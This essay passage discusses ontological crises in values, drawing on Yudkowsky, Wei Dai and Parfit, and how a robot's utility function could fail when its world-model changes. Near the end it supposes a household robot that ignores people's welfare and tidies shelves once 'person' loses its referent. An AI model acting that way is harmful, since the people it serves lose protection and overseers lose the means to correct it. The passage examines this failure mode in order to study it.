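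In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky considers a believer who thinks that goodness is whatever God wants, and then discovers that God doesn't exist. This person could despair at God's absence, find the nearest thing to God and obey that, or go back to the moral feelings that came before the theory and fit them to a world without God. Yudkowsky argues that a confused person will usually find the last option the most attractive.

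His argument against switching to the nearest substitute uses an old theory of heat. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Imagine someone who valued warmth, learned this theory, and concluded that they valued caloric. When scientists discover that there is no such fluid, this person would do better to go back to valuing warmth, because they came to value caloric only through a factual mistake. If they instead looked for whatever most resembles caloric, they might end up valuing electricity.

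It isn't always clear how far back to go. Many people came to believe in equal rights partly because they thought God had created all souls equal, and Arbital notes that Christian theology seems to have contributed to the movement against slavery. Someone who discarded every moral belief with a factual mistake in its history might lose the belief in equal rights, and the feelings babies are born with may not be enough to rebuild it. But many explicit moral theories are incoherent or cruel, and an AI that tried to preserve them all might end up with a muddled set of values. Yudkowsky leaves the question open.

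### Persons in a world of atoms

Dai thinks the more serious crisis comes from physics. We think of the world as containing ourselves, other people and objects, and our values apply to those things. Physics describes particles and fields, and nothing in that description marks which of them make up a person or a pain. Dai imagines a robot that collects loose change around a house. A prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function can't take the new model as input.

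Dai thinks people can still act on their values after learning physics because they keep their everyday model of the world and add rules for when to consult physics, as an engineer does when calculating whether a bridge will hold. This lets us use physics without deciding which movements of particles are pain. But Dai doubts that this will be enough if minds can one day be copied a million times or merged. Cases like that of Parfit's patient would then be common, and the everyday model assumes that each person is a separate individual.

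Yudkowsky argues that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. For example, if we care about the world being warm and learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles, we should still care about warmth. We might instead conclude that heat doesn't exist, because imagining moving particles doesn't feel warm. According to Arbital, this conclusion mixes the fact that heat consists of moving particles with the judgement that only a basic ingredient of the universe could be worth caring about.

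This default works well for heat, socks and probably persons, because in each case the parts make up what we valued. It helps less when a concept splits. If we had valued "heat" in both fireplaces and chilli peppers, we would find that the two have little in common. Arbital suggests that both might inherit the value by default, but that the discovery could also change how we feel about one of them.

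Consistency doesn't force anyone to accept the default either. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as one that cares about moving particles, and neither wants to become the other. Yudkowsky accepts this, and addresses the argument to people who are still confused and would rather not end up valuing nothing. Dai thinks we should take seriously the bleaker possibility that any way of translating our values into physics would seem arbitrary to us, because evolution put our everyday model together haphazardly.

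Parfit also thought that persons consist of nothing beyond bodies, brains and connected experiences, but he concluded that some of our concerns should change. He argued that if the fact that a future person will be me only redescribes facts about bodies, brains and experiences, it can't matter in itself. He found this liberating, and wrote that he cared less about his own death and more about other people. Under Yudkowsky's default, by contrast, learning what persons are made of should leave our concern for them roughly unchanged.

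The philosopher Mark Johnston objected in the 1990s that Parfit's reasoning would imply that nothing matters, since everything we value consists of particles and the position of a particle doesn't matter in itself. Parfit replied that he meant only cases where the higher-level fact is a matter of how we choose to describe things. Once we know everything about Left and Right, we learn nothing more by deciding whether to call either of them "her". Pain is different, even if it consists of events in the brain, because being in pain isn't just a matter of how we describe those events.

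If Parfit is right, an agent needs to know which kind of concept it has before deciding whether to keep the value. It can rebind "pain" to whatever pain consists of. For "the same person", it should ask what people wanted from survival and value that instead. Johnston was more conservative about the division case. He thought we could reasonably extend our self-concern to Left and Right as a special case, without concluding that identity had never mattered in ordinary life.

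### What a machine could do

A person who drops a value usually has many others left, but a machine with a simple utility function may not. Suppose a household robot's utility is 1,000 times the welfare of the people in the house plus 1 for each tidy shelf. If an update to its world-model leaves "person" without a referent, dropping the value is the most dangerous response, because the welfare term is then the same for every plan and the robot will do whatever tidies the most shelves.

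Moving the value to the nearest match may do better when the concept is only slightly wrong, because a slightly wrong concept of a person still includes most people. But when the concept refers to nothing, the nearest match may be worthless, as electricity is to someone who wants to be warm. In that case, Wentworth's preference for an error message over the nearest wrong answer makes sense, as long as the robot stops tidying when it gets the error.

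To recover the purpose of a value, the robot would need to know why its designers chose it. They may have recorded their reasons, as Anthropic did in its constitution for Claude. But those reasons also use concepts, such as "harm" and "consent", that can split or turn out to refer to nothing.

The robot could ask its programmers, but as noted earlier, it may not recognise them if its instructions describe them in terms of an outdated physics. The problem is worse when the failed concept is "person", because a programmer is a person who wrote the program. If "person" refers to nothing, so does "programmer", and the robot would need the answer before it could find anyone to ask. If "person" has split instead, and a programmer has become a Left and a Right who disagree, the robot has to decide whose answer counts.

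Dai's account of how people cope suggests a partial remedy. The robot could keep its old model running alongside the new one and use the old concept of a programmer to find someone to ask. This should work if the old model still identifies people correctly in ordinary circumstances, as our own everyday model does. The programmers would also have to settle the question before the robot began using the new model to make decisions, and a question about Left and Right might take them longer than the robot could wait.
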